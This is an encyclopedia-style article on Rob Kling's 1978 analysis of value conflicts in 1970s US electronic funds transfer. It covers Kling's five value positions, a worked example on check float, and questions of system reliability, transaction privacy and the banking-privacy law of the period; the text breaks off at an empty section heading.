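# Rob Kling's 1978 analysis of value conflicts in electronic funds transfer

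## Electronic payment in the 1970s and how Kling came to study it

"Value Conflicts and Social Choice in Electronic Funds Transfer System Developments", by the American computer scientist Rob Kling (1944–2003), appeared in August 1978 in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly journal of the Association for Computing Machinery. Electronic funds transfer, or EFT, means moving money between accounts by computer message instead of by cash or paper check. Americans were then arguing over who should run EFT systems, how dependable the systems had to be and who might look at their records. Kling argued that the people in these disputes started from different views of which good should come first. He called these views value positions and distinguished five, including one that puts the profit of firms first and one that puts civil liberties first. He used the five to analyse market arrangements,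 system reliability and the privacy of transactions. The "social choice" of the title is a society's decision about which technical arrangement to have and how fast to introduce it.

### The forms of EFT

Banks already sent money by electronic message. In 1975, the wire network that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ran for banks carried almost seven times the dollar value of the checks the Federal Reserve cleared. But wires were far fewer than checks, and the average wire was for about $1.8 million. The attempt to pay wages, grocery bills and mortgages electronically was new in the 1970s. Several quite different systems were being tried at once, all under the name EFT. The National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers, which Congress had created to study the subject, held a two-day workshop in 1976 partly to define EFT. Vidan (2020) recounts in *Checks and Balances* that the members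 discarded every definition that seemed too narrow.

The automated clearing house was the form of electronic payment best suited to wages. If workers agreed to have their pay sent straight to their bank accounts, their employer put the whole payroll on magnetic tape and delivered it to the company's bank. That bank credited the workers who were its own customers, merged the remaining entries with those of other employers, and passed a combined tape to the clearing house. A computer there sorted the day's entries by receiving bank in a single run, usually within an hour. Each receiving bank got a list of the accounts and amounts to credit, on tape or, if it had no equipment for tape, on paper. The banks settled the net sums as they did for checks. Because the clearing house worked in daily batches, it suited payments due on known dates, such as pensions, social security, and mortgage payments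 that the borrower had authorised in advance. Bills that varied from month to month were harder to handle, since many people did not want to let a company withdraw whatever it chose to bill.

A customer used a teller machine to deal with her own bank. She inserted a card with her account details on a magnetic stripe, keyed in a personal identification number, and could then withdraw cash, make a deposit or move money between her accounts. If a line connected the machine to the bank's computer, her balance changed at once. Otherwise, the machine kept a record that the bank collected and processed later. A machine could cost more than $40,000.

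A point-of-sale terminal stood at a shop's checkout. In its simplest use, it only let the clerk confirm that a customer's check was good, and the banks then processed the paper check as usual. A debit card made the check unnecessary. The terminal read the card and the clerk entered the price. If the shop and the customer used different banks, the message went through a switching centre that linked the two banks' computers. The computer at the customer's bank verified the card and the identification code, checked that the account held enough money, and immediately deducted the price, while the shop's account rose by the same sum. The customer and the shop each got a printed record at the checkout. The same terminal could also handle a credit card, but then the customer was borrowing the money and would pay later.

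### Why banks wanted it

The bank that received a check printed the amount on it in magnetic ink so that machines could read it, then sent it to the check writer's bank, either directly or through a clearing house, another bank or the Federal Reserve. The writer's bank debited the account only when the check arrived, and later returned the cancelled check to the customer with the regular statement. On average, a check was handled about ten times and passed through two and a third banks.

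Americans wrote more than 24 billion checks in 1974, and the number had been growing by 7.3 percent a year, fast enough to double in about ten years. Industry forecasters had been warning since the late 1960s of what Vidan quotes as the "anticipated paper-crunch of the 1970s". Machines already did most of the sorting and bookkeeping, but tellers still took checks over the counter, clerks keyed in the amounts, and couriers carried the paper. In one survey of Atlanta banks, the bank spent 10.6 cents on a check drawn on another bank, and more than 80 percent of that went to receiving the check at a branch and encoding it. Further automating the paper system would therefore save little, and rising wages would make the system more expensive.

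Vidan reports that in November 1976 Louise Cook wrote in an Associated Press story that each check cost the bank 32 cents and each credit card transaction 55 cents. Even cash cost 15 cents, which surprised many readers. The figure for checks looks high. Another estimate put the cost of processing the 25 to 30 billion checks of 1975 at around $6 billion, or about 20 to 24 cents each, and the Atlanta survey's figure was lower still. These estimates did not all count the same things. When Kraemer and Colton (1979), in *Overview of the EFT symposium*, introduced Allen Lipis's comparative study of payment costs, they remarked on how little anyone knew about the cost of the existing systems, let alone the proposed ones. If Cook's figures were even roughly in proportion, a bank had good reason to replace checks and credit card slips but much less reason to replace cash.

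Paper checks were also slow to clear, which created float, money credited to one account but not yet debited from another. Banks wanted to eliminate float, and some also saw EFT as a way to win customers from their rivals.

Electronic transfer had almost the reverse cost pattern to checks. Nearly all the expense lay in computers, terminals and lines, and each additional payment added very little. Estimates for the Atlanta clearing house put the monthly cost at $2,150 for 20,000 payments, or nearly 11 cents each, and at only $4,160 for 550,000 payments, or less than one cent each. Actual volumes were far too low. In 1975 the Federal Reserve processed about 5.9 million electronic items at a cost to itself of some 7 cents each, and 11.4 billion checks, roughly 1,900 times as many, at about one cent each. A bank that built an electronic network and failed to fill it would be paying for both that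 network and its check processing.

### The cashless society and what was in service

Forecasts of electronic payment assumed that customers would adopt it. In a 1966 speech, George W. Mitchell, a governor of the Federal Reserve Board and later a member of the National Commission, had described the goal as eliminating bad checks, float, and the work of sorting checks, storing them and shipping them between banks. This was commonly called the "cashless, checkless society". According to Vidan, Mitchell's peers thought him a visionary who was somewhat optimistic about dates. A magazine passage reprinted in MIT Technology Review's *40 years ago electronic money is too easy* likewise described the EFT era as "undoubtedly on its way", but included a warning from Gordon B. Thompson of Bell Northern Research. He feared that television viewers who could pay by putting a card into a slot would buy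 on impulse from their sets.

People closer to company accounts expected less of EFT. EDP Analyzer (1977), a newsletter for data-processing managers, preferred the term "less-check" society. Its investigators concluded that "pure" EFT would for some time have little effect on how American companies paid and collected money, although mechanised systems supporting existing methods were spreading fast.

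In an overview first written in April 1978 and revised in July 1979, Kraemer and Colton found automated clearing houses, teller machines, point-of-sale devices and preauthorised payments working in a number of areas of the country. None had displaced paper, and they wrote that the future of cash and checks "seems assured, at least for the next few ...". Consumers were wary, and some systems handled too few transactions to earn bankers or retailers a reasonable profit. Much of the resistance came from financial institutions, which regulation had protected from vigorous competition since the bank failures of the Depression and which wanted to keep that protection. Teller machines did spread, as did better equipment for processing checks.

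Customers had good reasons to keep using checks. Federal rules barred banks from paying interest on checking accounts, so banks rewarded depositors by usually charging less for each additional check than it cost to process. Customers also got their cancelled checks back as proof of payment. Surveys found that most people were content with the existing system, and many feared that preauthorised deposits and withdrawals would make them lose control of their finances. Teller machines also worked against the forecast of a cashless society. Dutton (2021) recalls in *Value Tradeoffs for a Cashless Society* that they made cash easier to get, so people could use it for a larger share of their purchases.

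In 1978, writers on EFT were dealing largely with pilot schemes and plans. This limited their evidence, but it also meant the country could still choose among different designs.

### Kling at Irvine

Kling came to the subject from computer science. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 1971, with a thesis on reasoning by analogy in problem solving, and taught at the University of Wisconsin before moving to the University of California, Irvine, in 1973. Haigh (2003), in the obituary *Rob Kling*, writes that Kling's interests then shifted to the place of computers in society and public policy. In his first year at Irvine he set up a doctoral specialism called Computers, Organizations, Policy, and Society within the school of computer science, and in 1976 he became chairman of an international working group on the social accountability of computing.

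He also joined the university's Public Policy Research Organization, which Kenneth Kraemer directed and where his colleagues included John Leslie King, James Danziger and William Dutton. Their main work was the URBIS project, which Dutton calls one of the first systematic evaluations of computing in American governments. Studies of this kind shaped how Kling read promises about computers. *On Rob Kling*, by Robbin and Day, traces his scepticism to what he saw in organisations and to his critical reading of other people's research, which led him to conclude that computer systems in use turned out very differently from what the prevailing theories predicted. He still used those theories where they explained something, and otherwise borrowed from sociology and political theory.

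EFT became a shared interest of the Irvine group. The Public Policy Research Organization helped run a workshop in Washington in November 1976 and a conference in Boston in June 1977, both meant to draw up a research agenda. King and Kraemer (1978), in *Electronic funds transfer as a subject of study*, proposed following the technology over the long term, from how it emerged to its specific effects. Kraemer and Colton complained that there was extensive debate about EFT policy but "almost no systematic research". Kling published his papers on EFT while his colleagues were still asking for the data, and he could not have waited for such studies if he wanted to influence the decisions.

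### From the 1976 report to the 1978 article

The earliest of these papers in Kraemer and Colton's bibliography is "Passing the Digital Buck: Unresolved Social and Technical Issues in Electronic Funds Transfer Systems", a June 1976 technical report from Kling's department. An eight-page paper, "EFTS: Social and Technical Issues", followed that autumn in *Computers and Society*. In June 1978 he presented a companion paper, Kling (1978), *Electronic fund transfer systems and quality of life*, at the National Computer Conference in Anaheim, California. The sixteen-page article in *Communications of the ACM* came out two months later.

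In the abstract of the 1976 report, which Dutton reprints, Kling wrote that automated transfer had gone from "a technologist's pipe dream to an emerging reality", with financial benefits for the institutions that exploited it. He warned that full-scale systems might cause the public more problems than they solved, and added that few of these problems "have been systematically articulated". He said the report would explain the mechanics of EFT and its benefits to its promoters, but would emphasize "a variety of the problems" and place them "in context", though he did not say what context.

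Dutton credits Kling's report with pioneering the social and ethical questions about EFT, especially privacy, but others had already raised such questions. Kraemer and Colton list a 1970 article titled "A checkless society or an unchecked society?", and Haigh notes that many prominent computer specialists of the decade worried about privacy and automation. Kling himself claimed only that others had not set out the problems systematically.

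A related paper from Irvine, *Social choice and technical problems in electronic funds transfer systems*, has an abstract that repeats the 1976 one almost word for word until the last sentence. The 1976 version ends with the aim of placing the problems in context, while this one ends with the aim of examining EFT's benefits and social problems "in the context of enduring value conflicts". The paper is undated, but its wording suggests that it was probably written between the 1976 report and the 1978 article. By August 1978, Kling had put value conflicts at the front of the title and sorted them into five positions.

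Kling was not the first to look at EFT this way. Kraemer and Colton cite his article alongside a 1975 report by James Rule for the White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy, "Value Choices in Electronic Funds Transfer Policy". In 1974, Cox had pointed out in *Developing an Electronic Funds Transfer System* that people disagreed about EFT sometimes because they did not know the facts and sometimes because they could see that a given step would serve some interests and harm others. More research can help with the facts, but it does much less to settle whose interests should count. A list of problems like the one Kling offered in 1976 tends to hide that second kind of disagreement, because it is written as if everyone would recognise its items as problems. Eliminating float, for example, saved a bank money but hurt a customer who wrote checks a few days before payday. The two could agree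 on every fact about how the system worked and still want different systems.

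## The five value positions and how the analysis works

Kling named his five value positions private enterprise, statist, libertarian, neopopulist and systems. Each is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified view that few people hold in its pure form. Kling defined them in general terms, but there are many examples among the people who argued about EFT in the 1970s.

### The positions

In the private enterprise position, the profit of the firms that provide or use a system comes first. Privacy for customers and data for the government are secondary, and worth paying for mainly when customers would otherwise leave. Banks and retailers often argued this way. Vidan reports that in October 1976 the CBS presenter Dan Rather told viewers of *60 Minutes* that bankers make money by moving money quickly, so it was no surprise that they wanted faster systems. The position does not always favour banks,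 because the fee a bank charges to connect a shop's rented terminal reduces the shop's profit.

The statist position puts the strength and efficiency of government institutions first. Its holders would let the state's need for records, or for ways to enforce citizens' obligations to it, outweigh customers' privacy and banks' costs. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 follows this reasoning, since it required banks to keep transaction records in case law enforcement later wanted them. The position can also support harmless aims, such as an agency's wish to pay pensions cheaply and on time.

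Kling's libertarian position is about civil liberties, such as those in the Bill of Rights, and has little to do with free markets, so the name may mislead a modern reader. People who held it would accept lower profits or a less efficient government to protect those liberties. Civil liberties lawyers took this position, and so did an Indiana resident who wrote to the National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers that EFT was "a threat to our personal freedom as American citizens".

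Holders of the neopopulist position want institutions that ordinary people can understand and that serve their needs, and would give up some profit or technical sophistication to get them. Consumer advocates usually took this position. Shick complained in *Some Impacts of Electronic Funds Transfers on Consumer Transactions* (1974) that writers on EFT had ignored the consumer "except as an abstract target of marketing studies". Some people who wrote to the Commission argued for the position from their own experience. A retired couple in Nebraska wrote that a checking and savings account was almost the only thing, apart from voting, "over which we still have control". They asked how they were to teach their grandchildren to handle money if the children never received or wrote a check.

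The systems position, which an engineer might be expected to hold, is that the system should above all be technically well organised, efficient and reliable. Someone who holds it would scrap a paper procedure for being slow and clumsy, even if its users were content with it, and might prefer one common standard to several profitable rival networks.

None of the positions belongs to a single group. Schuck observed in *Electronic Funds Transfer* in 1975 that many bankers, businessmen and banking regulators shared one "grand vision" of a paperless system in which money would move almost instantly. Their employers and interests differed, but they all talked about EFT as engineers would. William O. Douglas and Thurgood Marshall were government officials, but as Supreme Court justices they dissented on civil liberties grounds when the court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974. John Diebold's company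 surveyed bankers about EFT in the 1960s and helped spread the idea of the cashless society, but Diebold wanted to keep some features of older forms of payment. Vidan quotes his fear of a "relentless, inhuman system" that would dispose of people's money regardless of errors or changes of mind.

### From a proposal to a disagreement

Applying the analysis to a particular proposal takes four steps. The analyst first names the exact arrangement being proposed. The term EFT covers both a nightly batch of wage payments and an instant debit at a checkout, so it is of little use to ask whether EFT in general is good for the public. Kling developed this step further in a companion paper, *Alternative EFT developments and the quality of life* (1979), which set up a "design space" for describing the alternatives before comparing their social effects.

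The analyst next identifies the benefit that the proposal's advocates value most. Advocates usually promise several, so the analyst asks which one they would keep if they could keep only one. If a bank advertises a teller machine as a convenience but would remove the machine as soon as it lost money, the bank's managers are arguing from the private enterprise position.

The analyst then works through the other four positions and asks what someone holding each one would object to. This step is the most useful because it can produce objections that nobody in the discussion has raised. For example, bankers and equipment makers can discuss a payment network for days without asking whether customers could understand their own statements.

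Last, the analyst applies Cox's distinction between disagreements about fact and disagreements about value. The objection that customers will lose track of their spending is a prediction that a trial can test. But two people who agree on how often the police will look at payment records may still disagree about whether the police should be allowed to, and then someone must have the authority to decide.

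### An example: removing float

The removal of float illustrates how the steps of the method fit together, though the example does not come from Kling's article.

Suppose a household writes a $400 rent check on Monday. It has $150 in its account, and $300 in wages will arrive on Wednesday. The landlord's bank credits him on Monday, but the check takes four days to reach the household's bank, which debits the account on Friday. At 5 percent a year, four days' interest on $400 is

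$400 × 0.05 × 4/365 ≈ $0.22.

The household would earn the 22 cents only if it had $400 in a savings account in the meantime, because banks could not pay interest on checking accounts. It matters much more that the check clears. On Friday the account holds $450, and paying the rent leaves $50. If the check had reached the bank on Tuesday, it would have bounced, and an instant electronic debit on Monday would have failed. From Monday to Wednesday the household is in effect borrowing $250 without asking for a loan.

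The starting point for measuring float makes some difference. Winkler, in *The National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers*, measured it from the writing of the check to the charge against the account, as the person writing the check experiences it. If the landlord's bank had waited until Friday to credit him, the household would have had the same four days of float, but the landlord would have borne the cost and the banks would have had no reason to complain about float.

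The National Commission had little doubt that float should go. Vidan recounts that its executive director, Jack Benton, told a newspaper in October 1976 that the change would benefit "those of us who pay our bills on time" and write checks only against money they have. Merchants would get cheaper access to records showing that such people were responsible customers. The Commission's final report, a year later, acknowledged that consumer advocates worried about losing float, and cited a Kansas survey suggesting that most consumers had at some time written a check knowing that their account was short. But the Commission wrote that it "was not able to determine to what extent consumers need and value float" and recommended leaving the matter to the market. If customers wanted to pay later, banks or merchants could offer deferred payment as a service.

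From the private enterprise position, this is a sensible answer. Twenty-two cents matters little to a household, but a bank that carried the float on a million such checks a year would forgo about $219,000 in interest. The bank would gain by ending the free delay, and could gain again by charging customers who still wanted it. But float is not always bad from this position. A company that pays its suppliers by check profits from every day the checks spend in transit, so its treasurer might want to keep the current system.

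A holder of the statist position would look first at the government's own money. When the Federal Reserve credits one bank before it has collected from another, it makes an interest-free loan, and ending float would end that loan. But the Treasury also writes many checks and benefits when they clear slowly. Whether a statist would favor ending float therefore depends partly on the relative size of the two sums, which is a question of fact.

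The libertarian objection is to Benton's second benefit, merchants' cheaper access to payment records. The four-day delay raises no civil liberties issue by itself, so a civil libertarian could accept instant debits and still refuse to let shops see who had been a good customer. Benton presented the two changes together, but a designer could adopt the faster payment without the wider access.

The neopopulist position is hard to apply here because Kling's definition includes both intelligibility and the needs of poorer households. A neopopulist could argue that float serves ordinary people whose bills fall due before their wages arrive, and that Benton had described only the customers who never need it. But an instant debit is also easier to understand, because the balance a customer sees is the money she has, with no outstanding checks to remember. A consumer advocate who cares most about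 intelligibility might therefore welcome the change, while one who cares most about poorer households would oppose it.

Electronic payment made it possible to remove float but did not make it necessary, because a computer can hold a payment for four days as easily as it can send it at once. To an engineer, float looks like a defect caused by moving paper. Robert E. Lee, who represented the Federal Communications Commission on the National Commission, praised payment by communication over the movement of paper in a speech called "No More Float", given within a week of the National Commission's first meeting in February 1976. A well-organised system, however, could have let every customer choose a payment date at no charge. The real dispute was over whether the delay should be standard or customers should have to pay extra for it.

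The dispute over float involves separate questions of fact and value. The Kansas survey is weak evidence because it covered only one state and "at some time" could mean every month or once in twenty years. The Commission was right that it did not know how much people needed float. A better survey could have measured how many households relied on it and how often their checks would have bounced without it. But even if such a survey had found that one household in ten relied on float every month, someone who shared Benton's outlook could still say that a bank owes nothing to people who write checks against money they do not have. A consumer advocate could reply that a payment system should fit the dates on which people are paid.

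Leaving the matter to the market still makes this choice, because a need for float then counts only where someone can profitably charge for meeting it, and a household with $150 on a Monday would struggle to pay. Vidan argues more broadly that the Commission imagined a public that would benefit from EFT and discounted everyone else. The Commission's treatment of float partly supports her. It printed the survey and the advocates' objection, so it had not overlooked the other public, but it required proof that people needed float and no similar proof that they would benefit from losing it.

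### Objections to the method

Kling did not derive his positions from a survey, and there may not be exactly five. One way to test them is against the more than 6,000 letters that the Commission received within about a week in November 1976. Many of the letters fit one of the positions. But an 18-year-old from Washington feared that tellers and bookkeepers would lose their jobs, and no position puts employment first. Other writers saw EFT as the mark of the Beast from the Book of Revelation. Equality is also missing from the positions, although Kraemer and Colton list a 1978 article in which Hiltz and Turoff asked whether EFT would increase inequality. Jobs and equality could be included in the neopopulist position as needs of ordinary people, but that position would then become a catch-all for objections that don't fit the others.

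Kling's five positions are a better way to sort the letters than the one used by the Commission's consultant, Larry Schwartz. Schwartz treated worries about privacy, unemployment and hidden costs as reasonable, but he put distrust of financial institutions and insistence on individual choice among "metaphysical issues", which he thought showed "a more visceral than rational approach to EFT". In Kling's scheme, the letters raising these "metaphysical issues" express libertarian or neopopulist commitments. An analyst using the scheme would not have to agree with the letter writers, but would have to answer them and could not dismiss them merely because they care about something other than cost.

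A more serious weakness is that the analysis has no rule for weighing one position against another. The float example makes the disagreement clear but offers no way to resolve it. The Commission had the same trouble at its first meeting, where members asked whether the nine tasks in their mandate were ranked by priority. Garth Marston abstained on Benton's nomination because he did not know what the objectives were. He thought Benton "admirably suited" if the job was technical, but had heard nothing to suggest that he was the right man if it was consumer protection. Sorting the nine tasks by value position would have explained Marston's difficulty without settling how he should vote.

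Klein and Hirschheim (1996) took up this gap for information systems generally. Following Kant's account of practical reasoning, they argued that developers need not only rules of skill, which concern how to do a job, and rules of prudence, but also rules for rational discussion of competing value standards, which they called design ideals. Without standards that people can justify to each other, they wrote, people cannot choose rationally between conflicting goals. The blog Eight to Late (2011), summarising a later version of the argument, gives the example of choosing whether to build or buy a system, since the two options have different economic and social consequences for different people. Rules of discussion might not have produced agreement about float, but they might have obliged the Commission to explain why its burden of proof fell on the households.

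The systems position may also not belong on the list. Bankers, tax officials and civil libertarians all have reasons to want a payment system that works, so technical quality may be a standard that every other position includes. The best evidence for a separate position comes from cases where quality conflicts with another goal. Lee wanted float gone because it was a flaw in the system, and a person who thinks this way will remove it whoever profits from it. Such cases occur, but the systems position probably has fewer committed holders than the other four, and many people who use its language are defending a profit or a budget.

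The best reply to all three objections is that Kling was trying to organise an analysis, not to measure opinion or calculate the right answer. An incomplete list can still serve that purpose if it helps people notice objections they would otherwise miss, and a weighing rule might even do harm by letting an analyst pass off a political decision as a technical result. Robbin and Day describe a similar purpose in Kling's later teaching, where he wanted students to analyse computer systems without automatically accepting the goals of whoever had commissioned them. The reply works well against the demand for a survey, but it is less convincing on the missing positions, because an analyst who uses the list as a checklist will tend to overlook whatever it omits, including the tellers' jobs.

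The positions also leave out power. An analyst can learn from them what a consumer advocate would object to, but not whether anyone has to heed the objection. Kling seems to have seen the need to consider power, since in the 1979 companion paper he defined quality of life partly by the relative power of the people in a setting, alongside their personal resources and feelings. On that definition, a household that loses float loses power as well as 22 cents, because the bank now decides whether the household may pay late and what to charge for it.

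### Later uses

Kling soon tried the approach outside banking. *Value conflicts in computing developments* (1983) compared EFT with the use of computers for teaching in primary and secondary schools, and used Brazil to examine parallels and contrasts between developed and developing countries. Kling held that the specific values in conflict depend on the culture and the institution, and offered the two cases as starting points for studying others. This partly concedes the objection about the list. If the values vary with the setting, the five positions describe American arguments about payment in the 1970s, and someone studying classrooms can reuse the procedure but has to work out again which goods people put first there. Kling returned to the subject in *Value conflicts in the deployment of computing applications*, presented at an Association for Computing Machinery conference in Philadelphia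 in 1984.

Allen (2005), in *Value conflicts in enterprise systems*, did the fieldwork that Kling's 1978 positions lacked. He worked as a participant-observer in a medium-sized manufacturing firm with an enterprise system, which is software that ties a company's departments to the same shared records. He saw departments disagree over whose work should take priority, how far they had to depend on other departments' commitments, and whether the firm evaluated them fairly. None of these conflicts matches any of Kling's five positions. Where employees felt that the firm had accommodated them in a balanced and legitimate way, they used the information in the shared system. Where the conflicts seemed too great, they ignored it or built their own records. Allen studied only one firm and presented the result as a preliminary theory, but it gives a practical reason to look for value conflicts early,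 since people who lose an argument about a system may stop using it. Allen credited Kling with the hope that people would make choices about computers "in a more socially benign way".

Kling kept the phrase for the rest of his career. In 1991 he and Charles Dunlop published *Computerization and Controversy*, an anthology on computers in society, with the subtitle "Value Conflicts and Social Choices". The second edition kept the subtitle, and by then the subject had grown far beyond payment. *The Centrality of Organizations in the Computerization of Society* (1996), one of Kling's lead articles in that edition, introduced a section on how computer systems support new services and change the competition between organisations.

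## Reliability and the privacy of transactions

Kling applied the five positions to reliability and privacy, among other subjects. The two are closely connected because a bank has to keep a detailed record of every payment to trace a mistake or a theft, and that record also shows what its customers have been doing.

### What can go wrong

An electronic payment fails if any part of the network it needs is out of service. When the shop and the customer use different banks, a debit card purchase needs the shop's terminal, a telephone line, the computer at the shop's bank, the switching centre and the computer at the customer's bank. If each of the five works 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, all five work at once about 95 percent of the time (0.99⁵). A household that makes five such purchases a week would then find the system down about once a month. A shop can accept a check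 even when every bank computer in the city is down, though it then risks taking a bad check.

A payment can also go through incorrectly. A clerk may key $84 instead of $48, or an operator may run a payroll tape twice. An instant debit leaves no time to catch the mistake before the money is withdrawn, and if the extra $36 empties the account, the customer's next payment fails.

Theft is another risk. Paul Armer, a former head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, testified about computer security at a Senate hearing in June 1975, and the magazine Computers and People (1975) printed an article based on his testimony. He said that practically no computer then in use had been built with security in mind and that students regularly broke into university machines. One outsider had dialled into a telephone company's ordering computer and had equipment worth several hundred thousand dollars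 delivered to places where he could collect it. Armer thought that the FBI's computer files leaked chiefly through the tens of thousands of police employees who had a legitimate reason to use them. Bank employees with legitimate access to their bank's computers pose the same risk.

The National Commission did little about this. Kraemer and Colton noted that its recommendations left the vulnerability of EFT technology "unattended", and their symposium included a paper by Donn Parker on losses from accidents, white-collar crime, organised crime and extortion. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied the subject a few years later. Its contractors included Kling, King, Kraemer and the Commission's former executive director, Benton. OTA's *Selected Electronic Funds Transfer Issues* (1982) found that thieves seemed to take more per theft from electronic systems than from paper ones,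 but found no real evidence of a higher crime rate. That last finding is only mildly reassuring, because OTA also found that victims underreported such crimes and that a thief could hide instructions in software that only a few experts in the bank understood.

### Who can prove an error

A customer's cancelled checks were good evidence if something went wrong, because she had written the amount and signed each one herself. If the bank charged her $84 for a check she had written for $48, the check proved the error. If someone had forged her signature, the bank generally bore the loss, because it had paid without her order.

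Most of the evidence about an electronic payment comes from the bank's computer. A printed receipt helps a customer dispute a wrong amount, but not a withdrawal she never made, because the thief has the receipt. An identification number doesn't work like a signature, because it looks the same in the log whoever enters it, so the customer has to prove that she was not at the machine.

Dorothy Judd had to dispute her bank's records in *Judd v. Citibank*, which a New York City court decided in 1980. Citibank's printouts showed $800 in withdrawals made with her card and number, and she produced a letter from her employer stating that she had been at work at the time. The judge believed her and rejected the idea that a machine's records must always outweigh a credible witness's testimony. But she needed an alibi for the exact minutes of the withdrawals, which few customers would have if the withdrawals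 were made on, for example, a Saturday afternoon.

The law of checks had developed around signed paper, and lawyers disagreed about how much of it applied to EFT. Shick argued in 1974 that consumers should not have to share the risks of the new system. Congress went some way towards this in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which it passed in November 1978, three months after Kling's article came out. The act requires banks to provide receipts at terminals and regular statements. If a customer reports an error within 60 days of the statement, the bank must investigate within ten business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that she did. If a malfunction stops a payment to someone who has agreed to be paid electronically, the customer does not have to pay until the system works again, unless the payee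 asks in writing for payment by other means.

### Checking a system in advance

Kling cites a mathematical result about how far anyone can check a computer's security beforehand. In "Protection in Operating Systems" (*Communications of the ACM*, August 1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman represented a computer's access rules as a table. Each row stands for a user or program, and each column for something it might use, such as a file of account balances. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that thing, such as reading it or changing it. Commands alter the table. One might let a file's owner give a colleague the right to read it, and another might add a row for a new user. A right "leaks" if some sequence of permitted commands can put it in a cell that did not contain it before. A bank would want to know, for example, whether any sequence could give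 a teller's program the right to change balances.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can determine, for every set of commands, whether a right can leak. They showed that the commands can simulate any Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing defined in 1936. The cells along the table's diagonal hold the symbols on the machine's tape, the commands carry out its steps, and the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that could always detect leaks could therefore always determine whether a Turing machine would finish, which Turing had proved impossible.

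Despite the theorem, a designer can still prove that a particular payment system is safe. General procedures also exist for systems in which every command makes only one change to the table, and for systems that never add users or files and so have only finitely many possible tables, although these procedures can be very slow. A real payment network keeps adding customers, shops and banks, so its designers would do well to keep the access rules simple from the start rather than rely on finding leaks later. Even a perfect check for leaks would not prevent outages, mistyped amounts or theft by a clerk who misuses her authorized access.

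### What each position asks of reliability

Kling's definitions imply quite different demands here, though the examples that follow are not his.

A bank that follows the private enterprise position pays for reliability only when it saves the bank more than it costs. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 errors a year at its customers' expense, averaging $60 each, and controls costing $40,000 a year would prevent nine in ten of them, or $54,000 of losses. If the bank has to refund its errors, the controls save it a net $14,000 a year. If customers usually can't prove an error and so bear the loss, the controls leave the bank $40,000 a year worse off, unless the errors would have driven enough customers away. The rule about who bears a loss therefore also affects how many losses there are.

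A neopopulist would make the bank bear the loss and would want customers to have evidence they can read and keep. This conflicts with the bank's reason for adopting EFT, because a bank that gives each customer a paper record of each payment cannot save the whole cost of handling paper. The receipts and statements in the 1978 act are a compromise between these aims.

Someone who holds the systems position would want spare computers and lines and a common security standard, which OTA found the industry still lacked in 1982. They might also want to shut down the paper system, since running both means reconciling two sets of records. A neopopulist would keep paper for when the network is down. A statist would worry about pensions arriving late, and about OTA's warning that someone far away could in theory destroy large stores of data for extortion or terrorism. The state might therefore require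 more protection than banks would buy.

For a libertarian, an error matters most when someone acts on it, for example by refusing a person credit. She would want customers to be able to see and challenge what the bank has on file. But she has reason to be wary of the transaction logs and audit trails that, as OTA explained, EFT services keep partly to guard against mistakes. The more exactly a bank can reconstruct a payment from these records, the more anyone else who gets hold of them can learn about it.

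### What an electronic payment records

A cash purchase need not leave any record of who paid. A check shows the payer, payee, amount and date, and an electronic payment at a terminal also records the place and the minute. EDP Analyzer pointed out in 1977 that such a payment identifies who is paying whom and sometimes why. A computer that holds the payments in one file can also sort them by payee, whereas an investigator looking for everyone who had paid a certain bookshop by check would have had to go through reels of microfilm at many banks.

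In Computers and People, Armer named three features that determine how useful an EFT system is for surveillance: the share of transactions it records, how far it centralises the data, and how fast the information moves. A daily batch can show where someone shopped yesterday, but an instant debit shows where she is each time she pays, which makes it possible to track her. Credit card and check authorisation systems already worked this way on a small scale. An operator could flag an account, and the next time the customer tried to buy something, the system could notify the police of her location. Armer had "no doubt" that people had already abused such systems, but he gave no example.

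He also described an exercise held at Georgetown University's Center for Strategic and International Studies in October 1971. Experts in computers, communication and surveillance were asked to imagine that they were advising the head of the KGB. They had two days to design a system for watching every citizen and visitor in the Soviet Union without being too obtrusive. They proposed an EFT system that would do the country's financial accounting and supply the statistics for central planning. Armer, who writes as one of the group, called it the best surveillance system they could imagine within the limit on obtrusiveness.

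The exercise is good evidence of what an EFT system could do, but much weaker evidence of how American banks would use one. The experts were designing for a state that could put every payment into one system, whereas Americans kept their accounts at thousands of separate banks. The condition that the system be unobtrusive also favored EFT, since people would use it for their own convenience. But the result is worrying because American customers would also adopt EFT for its convenience. Armer feared that bankers would be unable to resist pressure from the government, although he did not expect them to spy on anyone themselves.

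Kling did not think that leaving people free to use cash would protect their privacy unless they used it often. If someone normally pays electronically and withdraws cash for one purchase, that withdrawal "will stand out like a sore thumb".

### The law in 1978

Treasury regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to copy most checks, keep many records for five years and report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The California Bankers Association and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the act, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The majority held that requiring a bank to keep records was not a search, because the government had not yet seen them. Justice Marshall objected that the majority would call privacy claims "premature until such time as they can be deemed too late". Justice Douglas wrote in dissent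 that in a sense "a person is defined by the checks he writes", since they reveal his doctors, his political allies and what he reads.

Two years later, Marshall's complaint looked justified. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey business had used grand jury subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's records from two banks, and the banks did not tell him. The Court held, seven to two, that Miller had no constitutional ground to object because he had given the banks the information voluntarily and took the risk that they would pass it on. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that the disclosure was hardly voluntary, since nobody could take part in modern economic life without a bank account.

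This was the law when Kling's article appeared. In November 1978 Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which gave customers some of the protection that the Court had refused them. To obtain financial records, a federal agency now needs the customer's consent, a subpoena or summons, a search warrant or a formal written request. It normally also has to notify the customer, who can then object in court. But the act does not bind state or local police or private companies, and it largely exempts grand jury subpoenas, so it would not have helped Miller.

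### Where the demands on privacy conflict

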